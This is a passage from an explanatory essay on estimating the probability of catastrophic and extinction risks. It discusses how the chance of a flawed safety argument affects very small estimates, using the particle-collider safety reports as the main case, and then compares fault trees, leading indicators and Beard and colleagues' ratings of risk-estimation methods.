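The hazard could also have fallen. Moving some of the low hazard's weight to that hypothesis barely changes the 12.5%, because the low hazard contributes only about 0.04 percentage points of it.

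### The chance that an argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same reasoning to scientific safety reports. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the report's argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

In the two-hazard example, A means that the past still applies, and nearly all of the 12.5% comes from the second term.

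Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report is right. A reader might think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the total probability, a thousand times the report's figure. Lowering the report's estimate to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

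The correction matters only for very small estimates. The same possible flaw would hardly change an estimate of 10%. Errors can also make an estimate too high, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though most came from rounding or copying and few would overturn a conclusion. These rates are only a rough guide to physics, where serious errors may be rarer.

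Ord and colleagues argue that an argument can fail because its theory, its model or its calculations are wrong. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years using a theory of heat that didn't include radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

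### The collider reports

Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. Physicists had estimated that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island had a less than 2 in a billion chance per year of creating a dangerous clump of strange matter. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, more than a million times the estimate. The estimate could hold only if the danger was very unlikely to be real even when the argument contained an error.

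Ord and colleagues say that this argument turned out to be flawed. Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers would always find their own planet intact. Thomas's view implies that the argument didn't need correcting for this. Whichever view is right, some experts have been wrong about what the evidence shows, which makes it hard to accept odds of a few in a billion at face value.

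For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues work backwards from a level of risk that people might accept. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths and the disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the chance that the safety argument is seriously flawed and the disaster happens must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think it would be too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument for it.

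*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote an analysis of the black-hole danger, spoke of much smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper argues that such a number isn't robust, because the estimate is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen. The collider's years of operation since then without a disaster can't show whether the risk was one in a million or 10⁻⁴⁰.

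A better way to lower the second term is to add independent arguments. Mangano and Steven Giddings give three in their analysis. Several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth. If it neither evaporated nor stayed charged, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

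If each of the three arguments had an independent 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three fail would be one in a million. But the arguments share some physics, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that undermines all three would put the chance that they all fail above 1 in 1,000. The same caution applies to the three safety assessments that Scientific American's *Revisiting Doomsday at the LHC* cites in the physicists' defence. Repeating an assessment helps most when the second team could catch the first team's mistakes.

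### Does this inflate every imagined danger?

Any argument for safety might be flawed, but Ord and colleagues argue that this doesn't give every imagined danger a worrying probability. They consider the extreme case of dropping a pencil. They reason that nobody knows of a way for this to destroy the world, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, and the two risks cancel.

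Real cases are harder to estimate. In the comments on the forum post *horrible lhc inconsistency*, one person put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth at about 1 in 1,000, based on a guess at how often small minorities of scientists turn out to be right. Another objected that this would give any minority fear a 1 in 1,000 chance, so the probabilities of enough mutually exclusive fears would add up to more than 100%. A third replied that 1 in 1,000 was a sensible floor only without other evidence, and that cosmic rays and known physics justify a lower estimate.

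Our survival so far is a better test of this habit of mind than of any single fear. Suppose scientists tried 10,000 new things in the past century and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world. The chance of surviving them all would have been about 0.005%. If each had instead carried a one in a million chance, the chance of surviving them all would have been 99%. A forecaster can therefore reject 1 in 1,000 as a general rule, but can't reject one in a million, the figure in Ord and colleagues' example.

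In *Unknown unknowns*, the philosopher Robert Crease (2016) attacks a cruder version of the argument, saying that people who appeal to unknown dangers turn a lack of evidence into a reason to act. He trusts probabilities based on sound principles and observed frequencies, and thinks acting on ones that depend on untested assumptions would be foolish. His criticism is fair to the writer he targets, who wanted to close the collider but was vague about what it would do. But his standard is too strict as a general rule, because estimates that a new technology is safe often depend on untested assumptions too.

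The most useful reply is that P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, needs evidence of its own. If a student's proof that a bridge will stand contains a mistake, the bridge will almost certainly stand anyway, because bridges rarely fall and the mistake doesn't weaken the bridge. Finding a flaw in a safety argument only removes the reassurance the argument gave. If physicists are wrong about how black holes evaporate, they may also be wrong that a collider could make one. Making one would require gravity to be much stronger at short distances than anyone has observed.

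Ord and colleagues are right that a very low value for this term also needs support. The two-hazard forecast needs support too. To defend 12.5%, a forecaster needs evidence that the hazard has risen and that it could be as high as 0.5% a year. If it rose only to 0.05%, the same starting weight would give a forecast of 1.8%.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related objection called Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over their wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify the loss. The paper answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. People do claim such probabilities, but this won't persuade a sceptic who thinks the true probability is tiny.

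Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the 10% chance that they are right still raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million.

### Evidence for the starting weight

Engineers who certify aircraft software have a similar problem. A program without faults never fails, while a faulty one fails with some probability q on each flight. If p is the chance that the program has no faults, its chance of completing n flights without a failure is

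p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The two-hazard model with the low hazard set to zero describes software that may have no faults. Testing alone supports only modest claims about such software. According to *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), a program that has run for a given time without failing has only about a 50% chance of running that long again, even in the most favourable case. Engineers can support a higher figure by examining how the program was written and whether earlier programs from the same process had faults. If this makes them 99% confident that the program has no faults, the chance of no failures is at least 99%, however many flights there are.

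Forecasters of extinction also need evidence other than humanity's survival so far, and causal models can provide some. A *fault tree* starts with the disaster and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. A *Bayesian network* does this too but allows for failures that tend to happen together, as when the flood at Fukushima disabled several generators.

However, forecasters still have to estimate a model's inputs. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe two estimates of the chance that research on modified influenza viruses starts a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that containment then fails, but the results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. The model still helps because it splits the disagreement into parts, and records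 of infections among laboratory staff can inform one of them, even though nobody has a record of the pandemic itself.

Leading indicators are events that should happen more often if the hazard has risen, and that people would survive to count. Suppose the high hazard would also bring a disaster with a million deaths about once every ten years, and the low hazard would bring one every 200 years. The chance of 20 years without such a disaster is 12% under the high hazard and 90% under the low one, which favours the low hazard by about 7.4 to 1. If this evidence is independent of the 80 years of survival, it lowers the 12.5% forecast to 2.6%. A single such disaster in the first year would have favoured the high hazard by 20 to 1.

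It is hard to know how the smaller events relate to extinction. Beard and colleagues cite Gordon Woo's work on near misses and give the example of an asteroid impact with a 0.4% chance of happening each year. A century of records would probably contain no impact. But a circle with ten times the Earth's radius has 100 times its area, so about 40 such asteroids should pass through it in that century, and counting them would give a fairly accurate estimate. Geometry fixes the ratio of passes to hits for asteroids, but nobody knows the equivalent ratio for pathogens or nuclear weapons, and indicators can conflict. Laboratories have become more careful, for example, while cities have grown and people travel more.

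The record of past alarms could help too, if someone compiled one that included the forgotten warnings.

### Methods for estimating the risk

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. The claims covered the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. About 45% of their sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

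They rated ten methods on how well each uses the evidence (rigour), how well it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group could apply it, and how useful its results are.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
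| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models, such as climate models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgment | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys weighted by skill or reputation | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured group judgment | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
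| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The ratings are informal and describe the design of each method, so they can't show which one gives accurate forecasts of extinction. Beard and colleagues found no overall winner, but wanted researchers to use structured group judgment more. In the *Delphi technique*, for instance, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own.

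One of their examples shows how careful questioning can expose an unsupported status-quo prior. Manheim asked infectious-disease experts how likely a natural disease was to kill a billion people, and they disputed that this could ever happen. He then asked them to give a fundamental reason why it was impossible and to describe what such a disease would be like. Afterwards only one expert still ruled it out, arguing that public health measures would always be enough to prevent it.

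Structured discussion doesn't necessarily produce agreement, though, as the XPT showed two years after the review.

Tonn and Stiefel (2013), who had evaluated an earlier list of methods, suggested showing a panel of experts the results of every method before asking for an overall judgment. Beard and colleagues worry that this would blend different approaches and lose what each one adds. Several methods may also rest on the same opinion, which could mislead someone choosing a starting weight into treating them as independent support.

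Baum replied to the review in 2020 and observes in his summary, GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, that methods with better results are generally harder to use. The ratings support this, since none of the three easiest methods scores above low/medium on anything else, and the one with the best results is the hardest to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accept that there is a trade-off but think researchers could easily improve on both counts. That seems plausible, because stating assumptions and giving a range takes little effort, and many of the estimates they reviewed included neither.

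Baum also questions whether people always need to put a number on a risk. An action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. The forecasters who reached 12.5% and 0.28% could therefore agree on a cheap safeguard without settling their starting weights. They would have more trouble agreeing on an expensive one, because whether it is worth the money depends on the size of the risk.
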